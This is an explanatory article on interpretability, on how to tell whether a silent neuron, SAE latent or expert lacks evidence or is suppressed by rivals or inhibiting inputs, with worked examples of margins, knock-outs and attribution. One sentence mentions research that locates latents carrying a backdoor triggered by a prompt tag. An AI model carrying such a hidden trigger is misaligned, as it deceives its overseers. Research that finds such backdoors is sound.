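# Telling concept absence from rival suppression when a neuron outputs zero

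## Why a zero output has more than one cause

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A layer is made of many small components. Each component takes in numbers from the layer before and puts out one number, called its activation. A *unit* is any component whose output somebody wants to study. It is often a single neuron, the smallest working part of a network, but it can be something bigger.

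For many units, a zero output doesn't reliably show that a concept is absent from the input, because the output also depends on other units. Researchers usually give a unit a meaning by collecting the inputs on which its activation is high. If these are nearly all photographs of dogs' snouts, they call the unit a snout detector. But the unit can output zero on a photograph containing a snout that it matched quite well, if another unit matched something better and the network let only the better match through. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit going quiet "not because its evidence disappears, but because nearby competitors outrank it".

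### The score and the output

An ordinary neuron works in two steps. It first computes a weighted sum of its inputs,

$$z = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $w$ a list of weights that the network learned in training, and $b$ a constant, the bias. The neuron then applies an activation function to the sum. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: $\max(z, 0)$. The number before this second step is the unit's *score* and the number after it is the unit's *output*. Researchers who work on autoencoders write "pre-activation" for the score, and those who work on attention or routing write "logit".

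A toy neuron from *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) shows how much information the second step discards. It has two inputs, both weights are 1 and the bias is −2, so its output is $\max(x_1 + x_2 - 2, 0)$. The score is −2 when both inputs are 0, and −0.1 when they are 1 and 0.9. The output is 0 in both cases, even though the neuron is close to firing in the second.

A *competition* is an operation that makes a unit's output depend on the scores of other units, its *rivals*. The max operation keeps only the largest score. Top-k keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Softmax turns all the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, so one share can grow only if another shrinks. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2014) also counts the ReLU as a competition, between the weighted sum and a fixed value of 0. This comparison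 is useful, but the 0 is the same on every input, while a rival unit's score changes with the input. A unit competing with other units can therefore output zero on a new input even though its own score has not changed.

Top-k competitions are common in the systems that people now try to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or *latent*, may represent a concept that the model uses, and a top-k SAE lets at most $k$ latents be active per input. In a *mixture-of-experts* layer, a small component (the *router*) scores a set of sub-networks (the *experts*) for each token (a word or part of a word) and sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores.

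Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compare the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun in "yellow shovel". A top-k SAE has a fixed number of places for active latents. Once these are full, as Bolik and colleagues note, it cannot keep all the shovel latents on and add some for "yellow", because every latent that switches on pushes another off. A shovel latent can therefore drop to zero even if nothing about the shovel has changed.

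### Absence, suppression and the margin

A unit can output zero because it has no evidence of its own for what it detects (*absence*), or because it has such evidence but rivals or inhibiting inputs hold it at zero (*suppression*).

In a top-k competition two numbers give a first diagnosis. One is the unit's score, $a_i$. The other is the distance between that score and the *cutoff*, the value the score must exceed for the unit to get through. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on mixture-of-experts layers, gives the condition: an expert gets through if and only if its score is greater than the $k$-th greatest score, leaving its own out of the count. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, turn the condition into a quantity, which works for any top-k competition. The *margin* of unit $i$ is

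$$m_i = a_i - \tau_i,$$

where the cutoff $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th largest score among the other units.

Leaving out the unit's own score changes the margin only for winners. A loser has at least $k$ rivals ahead of it, so the $k$-th largest score is the same with or without its own. A winner's own score may be the $k$-th largest, and including it would then make the margin 0 no matter how far the winner is ahead of the best loser. With its own score left out, the margin is its lead over the best loser.

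When a unit outputs zero, a score of zero or below means it had no evidence of its own, while a positive score with a negative margin means it had evidence but its rivals outranked it.

The sign of the score is the first thing to check. Most units with negative scores also have negative margins, so in a sense rivals outranked them, but the ReLU would output zero even without those rivals. A latent can also rank in the top $k$ with a negative score. As $k$ grows, there may be too few positive scores to fill the places, and Huang and colleagues report that the $k$-th largest score in their SAEs is then frequently negative. The ReLU zeroes such a latent after it has been selected, so rivals did not cause the zero. Huang and colleagues count the two kinds of dropout separately for this reason.

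All of this assumes a ReLU. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) put a top-k step inside a small trainable add-on to a language model. They point out that top-k with a ReLU and top-k without one differ whenever fewer than $k$ scores are positive. Without a ReLU, top-k fills the remaining places with negative numbers, so units that match nothing have non-zero outputs.

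Now take three units with scores 5, 4 and −2, a competition that lets only the largest through ($k = 1$), and a ReLU.

| Unit | Score | Cutoff | Margin | Output | Output without unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | 5 | −7 | 0 | 0 |

Units 2 and 3 both output 0, so the outputs alone cannot distinguish them. Their scores can, and so can removing unit 1. Without unit 1, the cutoff for unit 2 falls from 5 to −2, and unit 2 outputs 4. Unit 3 now faces a cutoff of 4 and still outputs 0. If unit 2 is also removed, unit 3 wins only because no other unit is left, so its win is not evidence that its concept is present. The ReLU still turns its score of −2 into 0.

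### Three tests for a silent unit

The easiest test is to read the score, which takes one run of the network and access to its internals. The reading is sound if zero is a meaningful point on the scale and the score reflects only the unit's own evidence. The sign of the score is more trustworthy than its size. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) warns that the magnitude of a latent's activation is not well understood. There is little reason to think that magnitudes below the cutoff are any better understood.

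The margin has one fairly concrete reading in routers that add random noise to every score, like those in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. If the rivals' scores stay fixed and only the unit's own noise varies, its chance of getting through is $\Phi(m_i/s)$, where $m_i$ is the margin computed from the unit's noise-free score, $s$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 1$, unit 2 would get through on about 16% of draws and unit 3 almost never. But this probability measures only closeness to the cutoff. A unit with a score of −2 and a cutoff of −1 would also get through on about 16% of draws, even though its score shows no evidence for its concept, so the margin needs to be read together with the sign of the score.

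A more direct test is the *knock-out*, which removes the rivals, reruns the computation and checks whether the silent unit becomes active. Removing one rival may not be enough. If the scores were 5, 4.5 and 4, removing the winner would only promote the runner-up, and the third unit would still output zero. The competition also has to run again after the removal. Masiak and colleagues set latents to zero after the top-k step and do not repeat the selection, so no other latent replaces the ones removed. This suits their aim of finding the latents that carry a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a special tag in the prompt). Applied to the three units above, their procedure would give 0, 0 and 0, and unit 2 would look the same as unit 3.

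A further assumption is that removing a rival changes the cutoff but not the silent unit's own score. This usually holds within a single layer. If the rival is removed from an earlier layer, everything downstream changes, and a unit that turns on may be responding to a different input.

The remaining test is to assign credit through the competition. An *attribution rule* is a procedure that divides an output among the inputs that produced it. Many such rules start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount, but gradients work poorly for silent units. The three-unit block has an output of 5. Raising unit 2's score from 4 to 4.01 leaves the output at 5, and so does raising unit 3's score from −2 to −1.99, so both gradients are exactly zero. Unit 2's score would have to rise by more than 1 to change the output, and unit 3's by more than 7,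 but a gradient only measures the effect of infinitesimal changes.

*Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) describes a training loss that works on the five highest-ranked tokens, so the token in sixth place gets no gradient, however near it is to fifth. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats zero gradients like this as a weakness of every purely local method, including the popular one of multiplying each input by its gradient. When the gradient is zero, that product is zero however large the input is.

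The ReLU is also flat below zero, so a unit with a negative score has two flat steps between it and the output. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports this problem in SAE training. An auxiliary loss bypassed the top-k selection so that unused latents could learn, but many still received no gradient because their scores were negative and the ReLU blocked it. Using a leaky ReLU in the side path, which lets a fraction of each negative value through, restored the gradient. A gradient that skips the selection but keeps the ReLU could serve as a test, since it would be 1 for unit 2 and 0 for unit 3, but it would reveal only the sign of the score.

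One way to get useful attributions for losing units is to attribute the margin instead of the output. Unit 2's margin is $a_2 - a_1$, which has a nonzero gradient. Multiplying each score by its gradient gives +4 from the unit itself and −5 from its rival, which fairly describes a near miss. For unit 3 the same calculation gives −2 and −5, so it had no positive score for the rival to suppress. Lasy and colleagues apply this method to experts, tracing an expert's margin back to the SAE latents active on the token and estimating how much deleting each latent would change the margin.

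The other way is to compare the input with a *reference*, a neutral input that stands for "nothing here". *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the need for one with a small network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its two inputs grow, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, either alone would be enough to keep the output at 1. The gradient is zero for both, and setting one of them to 0 changes nothing, so gradients and one-at-a-time knock-outs both assign the inputs no importance. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, uses a reference where both inputs are 0 and attributes half of the output's rise to each input.

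Using a reference does not guarantee that the losing units get any credit. Shrikumar and colleagues show that one of their simpler rules, applied to the minimum of two inputs, gives all the credit to one input even though both are relevant. Shapley values divide the credit more fairly by averaging the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs can be added. If the three units start from reference scores of 0, unit 1 raises the output by 5 when added before unit 2 and by 1 when added after it, so its credit is the average, 3. Unit 2 raises the output by 4 or by 0, so its credit is 2. Unit 3 never raises it, so its credit is 0. The three credits add up to the output of 5.

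These numbers depend heavily on the reference. If all three units start from 4 instead, unit 1 gets a credit of 1 and the other two get zero, so the loser with evidence and the loser without it again look the same. Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of reference critical and rely on domain knowledge to make it, using a blank background for digit images and either typical letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence for DNA.

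### What a score is evidence of

A high score means that the input matches the unit's weights, but not necessarily that it contains the concept in the unit's label. All three tests have this limitation.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that an automatic method had labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label failed to activate the latent, which actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. A negative score from this latent on the sentence "She walks home" is good evidence that the sentence contains no film title with "Hates" in it, but anyone relying on the label would wrongly conclude that the sentence has no third-person verb.

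Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a stricter standard for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must activate on instances of the concept, and manipulating it must change the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. A score is evidence about only the first condition, and one score on one input is weak evidence. Huang and colleagues also treat a latent as a candidate unit of analysis that may not be a concept.

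"No evidence" can be a misleading description of a non-positive score, because an input can match the neuron's weights substantially and still fall short of the threshold set by the bias. The toy neuron with inputs of 1 and 0.9 had a weighted sum of 1.9, but its score was negative because the threshold was 2.

The simple rule can also fail for reasons unrelated to labels. A unit's score may be positive only because its weights are similar to the winner's. Training may have built the suppression into the weights, so the score is already low before any competition. The scores that go into a softmax also have no natural zero to compare them with.

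Inhibitory inputs can also make a zero ambiguous, even without competition between units. A score of −2 may combine 3 points in favour with 5 against. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, observe that after the ReLU such a unit looks the same as one that found nothing to respond to. The score before the ReLU may not distinguish these cases either, since an input that matches nothing can also leave a unit at −2 if its bias is −2. Bolik and colleagues read scores near zero as a weak match and strongly negative ones as suppression, whereas the simple rule treats both as absence. A single total cannot confirm their interpretation; that requires examining the positive and negative terms of the weighted sum separately.

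## A ReLU neuron held down by inhibiting inputs

One concept can suppress another without an explicit competition between them. If a neuron has a negative weight on an input from a detector for another concept, that concept lowers the neuron's score whenever it appears. In an example from Hesse and colleagues, a network has to tell Irish setters from Sussex spaniels. Setter features can raise its score for "Irish setter", and spaniel features can lower it. On a photograph of both dogs, a setter neuron with these weights could output zero even though the setter is clearly visible.

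### Splitting the score

Suppose the neuron's inputs come from an earlier ReLU layer, so that none of them is negative. The sign of each weight then decides whether an input pushes the score up or down, and the score splits into

$$z = E - I + b, \qquad E = \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i x_i, \qquad I = \sum_{w_i < 0} |w_i|\, x_i,$$

where $E$ is the excitation, $I$ the inhibition and $b$ the bias.

Suppose neuron A has $E = 0$ and $I = 1$, neuron B has $E = 6$ and $I = 7$, and neither has a bias. Both have a score of −1 and output 0, so the score can't separate them as it did the losing units in the three-unit block. Splitting the score into $E$ and $I$ separates them, because B has evidence and A has none. Knocking out the inhibiting inputs also does, because A still outputs 0 and B then outputs 6. As with rivals, removing only one of several inhibiting inputs may not be enough.

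Attribution works if it starts from the score. Multiplying each input of B by the score's gradient with respect to that input gives +6 for the excitation and −7 for the inhibition. Starting from the output is less reliable. Integrated Gradients, a popular method, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one. With a baseline of all zeros, B's score falls from 0 to −1, so the ReLU blocks the gradient along the whole path and every input receives zero attribution. Shapley values do better because they average each input's effect over both orders of adding the inputs. If the excitation is added first, it raises the output by 6 and the inhibition then lowers it by 6. In the other order, neither changes the output. The averages are therefore +3 for the excitation and −3 for the inhibition.

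The bias makes the diagnosis harder because it can hold a neuron down or keep it on by default. Neurons C and D below have the same score as A and B, but for different reasons.

| Neuron | $E$ | $I$ | $b$ | Score | Output | Output without inhibiting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 0 | −7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

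Neuron C is active unless something inhibits it. The knock-out switches it on even though nothing in the input excites it, so a knock-out alone would wrongly suggest that C had evidence of its own. Neuron D has some evidence but not enough to overcome its bias, and no input is suppressing it. Only B has evidence of its own and would also be active without the inhibition. Establishing this requires both the split and the knock-out.

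### Encoded absences

Hesse and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, give this kind of inhibition a formal definition. A neuron *encodes the absence* of a concept, in the context of an input $x$, if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation:

$$f([x, C = 1]) < f([x, C = 0]),$$

where $C$ records whether the concept is present. The term is slightly awkward next to "absence" as a cause of a zero output. A neuron that encodes the absence of spaniel snouts goes quiet when a spaniel snout is *present*, and if there is also a setter in the picture, the cause of its silence is suppression.

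Under the definition, the activation only has to be lower and need not reach zero. The definition can't be applied to the output of a neuron that is already silent, because an output of 0 can't fall any further, so the comparison has to use the score instead.

A network can encode the absence of a concept using a negative weight from a detector for that concept and a source of positive activity that the detector can cancel. The source can be another concept, an average over the previous layer, or the bias, as in neuron C. Hesse and colleagues also show that a network can learn this arrangement through training. They trained a two-layer network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from the channel that responds to green.

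### Why the usual tools miss inhibition

The clearest demonstration is a network whose weights Hesse and colleagues set by hand. It copies the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of how flies see motion. In the fruit fly, rightward motion excites certain neurons and leftward motion inhibits them, which lets the fly distinguish something moving to the right from an approaching predator, whose image spreads in several directions at once.

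The network receives two consecutive video frames. Its first layer compares neighbouring pixels across the frames and produces a left-to-right signal $L$ and a right-to-left signal $R$. The next layer has a *difference* output, $L - R$, with weights 1 and −1, and an *average* output, $(L + R)/2$, with weights of 0.5. When motion is equally strong in both directions, the difference output is zero, as it would be for a still scene. The average output would differ between the two scenes.

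Integrated Gradients and the highest-activating patch both make the difference output look like a detector of left-to-right motion. This description is correct but incomplete, because neither shows $R$. An attribution map can only mark what is in the input, and researchers normally compute it on an input from the class in question, where the inhibiting concept is usually missing. Images chosen for high activation usually lack the inhibiting concept too, because it would have kept the activation low. Many attribution methods also discard the sign, so any inhibition they detect looks the same as excitation.

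Hesse and colleagues propose two changes. *Non-target attribution* computes the attribution for a class on inputs from other classes. For the difference output, this means using the sequence with motion in both directions, where the right-to-left motion receives a negative attribution. *Feature visualisation by minimisation* searches for the input that gives the lowest score before the activation function, or more simply picks the least-activating patches in a dataset. For the difference output, the least-activating patch shows right-to-left motion. For the average output, the lowest activation is 0, which is correct because nothing inhibits that output.

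Minimisation shows what inhibits a neuron, but the image it finds will usually contain little that excites it. Neuron B's situation requires a *maximally tense image*, one that strongly excites and strongly inhibits the same unit. One way to search for such an image is to separate the weights into the unit by sign, compute $E$ and $I$ from the two groups, and maximise $E + I$ instead of $E - I$. The motion network's average output is already half of that sum. An ordinary search for high or low scores would miss a maximally tense image because its score can be close to zero.

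Attribution maps are noisy, including those from non-target attribution, and Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative value does not by itself guarantee that the neuron encodes an absence. Reading a negative value as inhibition also assumes that whatever replaced the marked region would be neutral.

Computing non-target attributions for every ImageNet class on every image would take too much computation, so they ran a smaller test on a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier). For each channel, a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions, they compared the images containing its 10 least-activating patches with 10 random images. The average negative attribution was 178.25 on the selected images and 112.44 on the random ones. Random images therefore produced about 63% as much negative attribution as images chosen for containing inhibitors, although some of the random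 images may have contained inhibitors too. A negative value on its own is weak evidence of an inhibitor, and a comparison with random images is much better evidence.

They ran such a comparison by inserting the suspected concept into an image and measuring again. In the green-pixel network, inserting a green pixel lowered the average activation of the "no green" output from 0.22 to −0.11 and raised the negative attribution from 0 to 10.44. The drop in activation is a measured effect of the intervention, so the conclusion doesn't depend on interpreting the map.

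### Inserting inhibitors into ImageNet photographs

The main experiment applies the same idea to three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch was either random, one of the channel's most activating or one of its least activating.

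| Network | No patch | Random | Most activating | Least activating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The random patches control for the damage that any pasted square does to an image. They lower the activation a little, while the least-activating patches lower it far more in the two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50. With least-activating patches of 64 × 64 pixels, the VGG19 average fell below zero, to −0.38, compared with 2.41 for random patches, even though these images had excited the channels most and most of each image was still there.

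The effect was smaller in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, though its figures are not directly comparable because they are based on the lowest value over the image's tokens. The effect also varied with depth in ResNet-50, where it was large in the first and last of the four blocks tested and modest in the two between them.

The averages don't quite show that individual neurons behaved like neuron B, because in the convolutional networks the activation is the channel's average over all positions in the image. A patch with a strongly negative value at its own position lowers this average even if the channel stays just as active elsewhere. A ReLU applied before the averaging would set those negative values to zero and remove that part of the drop.

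The same point applies to the count of affected channels. The least-activating patches produced significantly different activations from random patches in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. This is strong evidence that low-scoring patches keep their effect when moved to new images, but weaker evidence that each channel encodes the absence of a concept a person would recognise, which the definition doesn't require. Hesse and colleagues examined three channels more closely and found that each responded to one class and was inhibited by a related one, such as Border collies and Leonbergers. They selected three of the eight least-activating patches by hand for these illustrations, and for two of the channels the full eight include several different concepts.

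Pasting eight least-activating patches for the most important channel into images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly changed the prediction in 84% of cases, against 8% for random patches. But a patch showing a squirrel monkey also adds evidence for "squirrel monkey". Repeating the test without letting any neuron's activation rise reduced the figures to 8.2% for the least-activating patches and 3.5% for random ones. Inhibition alone therefore does change some predictions, but most of the 84% probably came from the evidence that the patches added for other classes.

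A more practical example is a skin-lesion classifier trained on images in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, appeared with a colourful patch. Hesse and colleagues first used a standard correction, which penalises the network for basing "benign" on the patch. The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one. The evidence of malignancy was still present in the lesions, and the attribution maps indicated that the patch was inhibiting the "malignant" output. Penalising this non-target attribution as well raised the 17% to 43%, so the network still missed more than half of the malignant lesions with a patch.

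### Labels that contain NOT

Some automatic labels for neurons include a negation, which looks like a sign of inhibition. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, label one neuron "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Of 128 randomly chosen neurons in an image classifier, 10 had labels of this "X AND NOT Y" form.

The method marks the pixels where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%, then searches for the logical formula whose pixels overlap best with the marked ones. It measures overlap by intersection over union, the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, if an image collection has 100 pixels of water, 40 of them blue, and the neuron is strongly active on exactly the other 60, the label "water" scores 60/100 and "water AND NOT blue" scores 60/60. The search therefore ranks the negated label higher.

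This calculation uses only whether each activation is above the threshold, so it doesn't show why the neuron was less active on blue water. Blue may have inhibited the neuron, or the neuron may respond to the texture of muddy water, which blue water lacks. The calculation would therefore give the same result for neurons A and B.

Real inhibition can also fail to appear in the label. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that adding "AND NOT Y" changes nothing if Y never overlaps with the rest of the label, and their algorithm discards such formulas. A spaniel's snout and a setter's snout occupy different pixels, so "setter snout AND NOT spaniel snout" would cover the same pixels as "setter snout", however strongly spaniels inhibited the neuron. They also find that when concepts do overlap, 10–40% of the labels found by the usual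 search are not the best available. A better search would find labels with higher overlap, but it would still measure only overlap. Better annotations would have the same limitation. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human annotations with a model's and still computes AND NOT pixel by pixel.

Hesse and colleagues tested these labels by pasting in patches that contained the negated concept. The negated concepts had essentially no inhibiting effect of their own. On the VGG19 channels with such a label, the average activation was 2.53 with a random patch and 2.51 with a patch containing the negated concept. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15.

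### How far to trust the split

The split into excitation and inhibition also has a weakness, because the same score can split differently depending on the baseline. Suppose neuron B has an exciting input of 6 with weight 1 and an inhibiting input of 7 with weight −1. With a baseline of zero, $E = 6$ and $I = 7$. If the baseline is instead a typical image on which both inputs are 6, only the inhibiting input has risen, by 1, so $E = 0$ and $I = 1$, the same as for neuron A. Zero is a sensible baseline when it means that an earlier detector found nothing, but it is less sensible for an input that is almost always on, because that input adds to $E$ or $I$ on almost every image without being evidence of anything in particular.

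The split also depends on the *basis*, the choice of quantities to treat as separate inputs. We can replace the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with their sum, 13, and their difference, −1, which together carry the same information. The score equals the difference, so the sum contributes nothing, the difference contributes −1, and the split is again $E = 0$ and $I = 1$. A knock-out also depends on the basis, since it has to set a particular quantity to zero.

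Using individual neurons makes sense after a ReLU layer because the ReLU acts on each one separately. But a concept may be spread over many neurons, in which case the useful quantities are directions in the layer's activations. Hesse and colleagues extend their definition to such directions. Adding the concept to the image itself avoids choosing a basis, but they acknowledge a difficulty with image editing. Removing an object from a photograph requires filling the hole with something else, which may also excite or inhibit the neuron.

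Finally, a concept can inhibit a neuron without a negative weight. Suppose a concept has positive connections to every neuron in a layer except one. It raises the activations of the others, and if the network then normalises the layer, rescaling the activations relative to one another, the remaining neuron's share falls. The split at that neuron would give $I = 0$, even though the concept is suppressing it.

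## A block in which only the strongest unit responds

Units can also silence one another without any negative weights. A *local winner-take-all* (LWTA) layer divides its units into small blocks. In each block the unit with the highest score passes that score on, and the others output zero. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, in *Compete to Compute*, built multilayer networks from such blocks in 2013. They took the idea from the brain, where cells often excite their near neighbours and inhibit cells over a wider area. In a block with scores $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the output of unit $j$ is

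$$y_j = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{if } h_j \ge h_k \text{ for every } k, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If two units tie, the one earlier in the list wins, so a unit can output zero even though its score equals the winner's.

These blocks have no ReLU, so a unit can win with a negative score and pass it on, as in top-k without a ReLU. Every block has exactly one winner, so the number of silent units carries no information. Srivastava and colleagues used blocks of two throughout their experiments, so half the units in a layer lost on every input.

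*Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) introduced the *maxout* block, which outputs only the largest of its scores. Srivastava and colleagues later described it as an LWTA block whose units share their outgoing weights. If the largest score is 5, the next layer receives 5 through the same connections whichever unit produced it, so the winner's identity is lost. An LWTA block sends the 5 through the winner's own connections, so the next layer can respond differently to different winners.

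### Which units win on which inputs

During training, the error signal reaches only the winners, so an input doesn't update the weights of the units that lose on it. A losing unit may still start to win on that input later, without any change in its own weights, if training lowers its rivals' scores.

Srivastava and colleagues recorded which units were active on each of 10,000 images of handwritten digits. For each digit, they kept the units that were active on at least 90% of its images, then counted how many of these units each pair of digits shared. Similar-looking digits such as 3 and 8 shared more units than 1 and 2 did. The sets for different digits were much more alike before training, so the specialisation came from training.

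In the later paper, Srivastava and colleagues tested how much information the pattern of wins and losses carries. They replaced every non-zero output with a 1, discarding its size, and classified each test image by finding the images with the most similar patterns. With an LWTA network, this gave 154 errors on 10,000 digits, compared with 142 for the network's own output layer. The zeros are clearly informative together, although a single zero is still ambiguous.

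Adding the losers' scores to the winning values can make classification less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the same nearest-neighbour method with maxout networks had an error rate of 43.6% using the pattern of winners, 41.4% using all the scores and 37.5% using only the winning values. The full set of scores includes the winning values, so its higher error rate can't be due to missing information. More likely, much of the variation in the losers' scores has little to do with the class of the image.

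### The knock-out step by step

In a winner-take-all block, the knock-out test works as follows:

1. Run the block and record the winner and its output.
2. Mask the winner by setting its score to minus infinity.
3. Run the competition again and record the new winner.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the winning score is zero or negative, or no unit is left.

The mask has to be minus infinity because a unit with a score of 0 can still win. In a block with scores of −1 and −3, setting the winner's score to 0 would make it win again, and the other unit would stay suppressed.

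Take a block of four units with scores 5, 4.9, 4.8 and −1.

| Masked units | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | – | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | – | – | 4.8 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | – | – | – | −1 |

Units 2, 3 and 4 look identical in the first run, but the repeated knock-out shows that units 2 and 3 had positive scores and unit 4 did not.

Removing one unit at a time, and restoring it before removing the next, would reveal only unit 2. Unit 3 would look just like unit 4, even though unit 3's score is only 0.2 below the winner's. In a block with one winner, the $r$-th ranked unit responds only after all $r-1$ units ranked above it have been removed.

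Removing all of a unit's rivals at once avoids this problem. Doing this for each unit in turn gives outputs of 5, 4.9, 4.8 and −1, which reveals every positive score regardless of rank.

### When the knock-out adds to the scores

Those four outputs are the four scores. If the block is isolated and its scores are accessible, the knock-out gives the same information as reading them but requires extra runs.

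Masking the winning unit is useful for finding out what the losing unit would have done to later layers. Suppose units 1 and 2 have scores of 5 and 4.9, and a neuron in the next layer has a weight of 1 on unit 1 and −1 on unit 2. The neuron normally receives 5. With unit 1 masked, unit 2 wins and the neuron receives −4.9, so a difference of 0.1 between the scores decided whether the neuron was strongly excited or strongly inhibited. In a maxout block with the same scores and a shared weight of 1, masking unit 1 only changes the input from 5 to 4.9. The scores alone therefore don't show how much masking changes the neuron's input.

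A researcher could work out the effect on the next layer from the weights. Over several layers, each change can affect which units win in later blocks, so the practical way to find the effect is to rerun the network. Transformers add a complication because removing some attention heads can make others more active.

Later layers also matter when the competition is soft. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the *softmax linear unit*, which multiplies each neuron's score by its softmax share of the layer. If the four units above made up the whole layer, their outputs would be about 1.83, 1.63, 1.44 and −0.001, so the close losers would still have outputs well above zero. A loser that is further behind outputs almost nothing. For example, with scores of 10 and 5, the second unit outputs about 0.03.

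Treating that 0.03 as zero would be a mistake because, according to the review, the weakly active neurons still carry many features packed together, and a later normalisation step can amplify them. Masking the loser and rerunning the later layers would show whether its small output still has an effect, which masking the winner would not.

### Whether a revealed response means anything

A unit that responds once its rivals are gone isn't necessarily detecting its concept. In *The Selectivity and Competition of the Mind's Eye in Visual Perception*, Kim, Daniali and colleagues (2020) built a model of the brain's separate processing of faces and objects, with two pathways of three layers each. They trained one pathway to reconstruct 10,000 photographs of faces and the other 10,000 general photographs from ImageNet, without competition between them. They then ran both on the same image, and whatever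 one pathway reconstructed left less for the other to respond to.

Kim and colleagues also ran each pathway alone, on 1,000 faces and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, to find out what the competition contributed. The two pathways' responses overlapped heavily on both kinds of image, and they concluded that neither pathway was significantly selective. With competition, the top layer of the face pathway responded to faces about twice as strongly as the top layer of the object pathway. A threshold on the ratio of the two responses then separated faces from other images with over 99% accuracy.

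Suppose the model is given an image of a chair and a researcher removes the object pathway. The face pathway's response rises because, on its own, that pathway responds to all sorts of images. Its task is to reconstruct whatever it receives, and its selectivity for faces came from competition with the object pathway. The rise therefore doesn't show that evidence for a face had been suppressed.

This result concerns the total response of each pathway, and individual units may have been more selective than the total. Units within a pathway also still competed with one another, so the experiment removed only one group of rivals. The result is still a good reason to test a silent unit on inputs without the concept after knocking out its rivals. If the unit responds just as strongly to those inputs, its response is very little evidence that it detects the concept.

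The same model shows how reading a score can go wrong. Its units have an internal state that rises with the match between the input and the unit's own pattern, and falls when similar units are active. Once the state settles, it is

$$u_m = q_m - \sum_{j \ne m} g_{mj}\, a_j,$$

where $q_m$ is the match, $g_{mj}$ is the similarity between the patterns of units $m$ and $j$, and $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$. The unit outputs $u_m$ if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise.

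Suppose two units have matches of 5 and 4.9, their patterns have a similarity of 0.9 and the threshold is 1. The first unit outputs 5. The second has a state of 4.9 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.4, which is below the threshold, so it outputs zero. This state shows almost no evidence because the first unit has already lowered it. The second unit's match, measured before the competition, is 4.9, and knocking out the first unit restores the state to 4.9. But 4.5 of that 4.9 comes from the second unit's resemblance to the first. Only 0.4 is evidence that the first unit's pattern doesn't already explain, so in this case the match and the knock-out both overstate what the second unit has detected.

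The competing units can also represent categories that exclude one another. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) trained networks with winner-take-all blocks near the output on data generated from known factors. When the data had five factors with five categories each and the network had five blocks of five units, three of five training runs solved their tasks perfectly. In those runs each block came to represent one factor and each unit one category, so a silent unit did mean that its category was absent.

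If one of the factors were shape, masking the "heart" unit on a picture of a heart would make another unit win, perhaps "circle", even though the picture contains no circle. Checking the sign of the score wouldn't help, because a score of zero has no special meaning in these blocks. The winner always outputs 1, so adding 10 to every score in a block doesn't change any unit's output.

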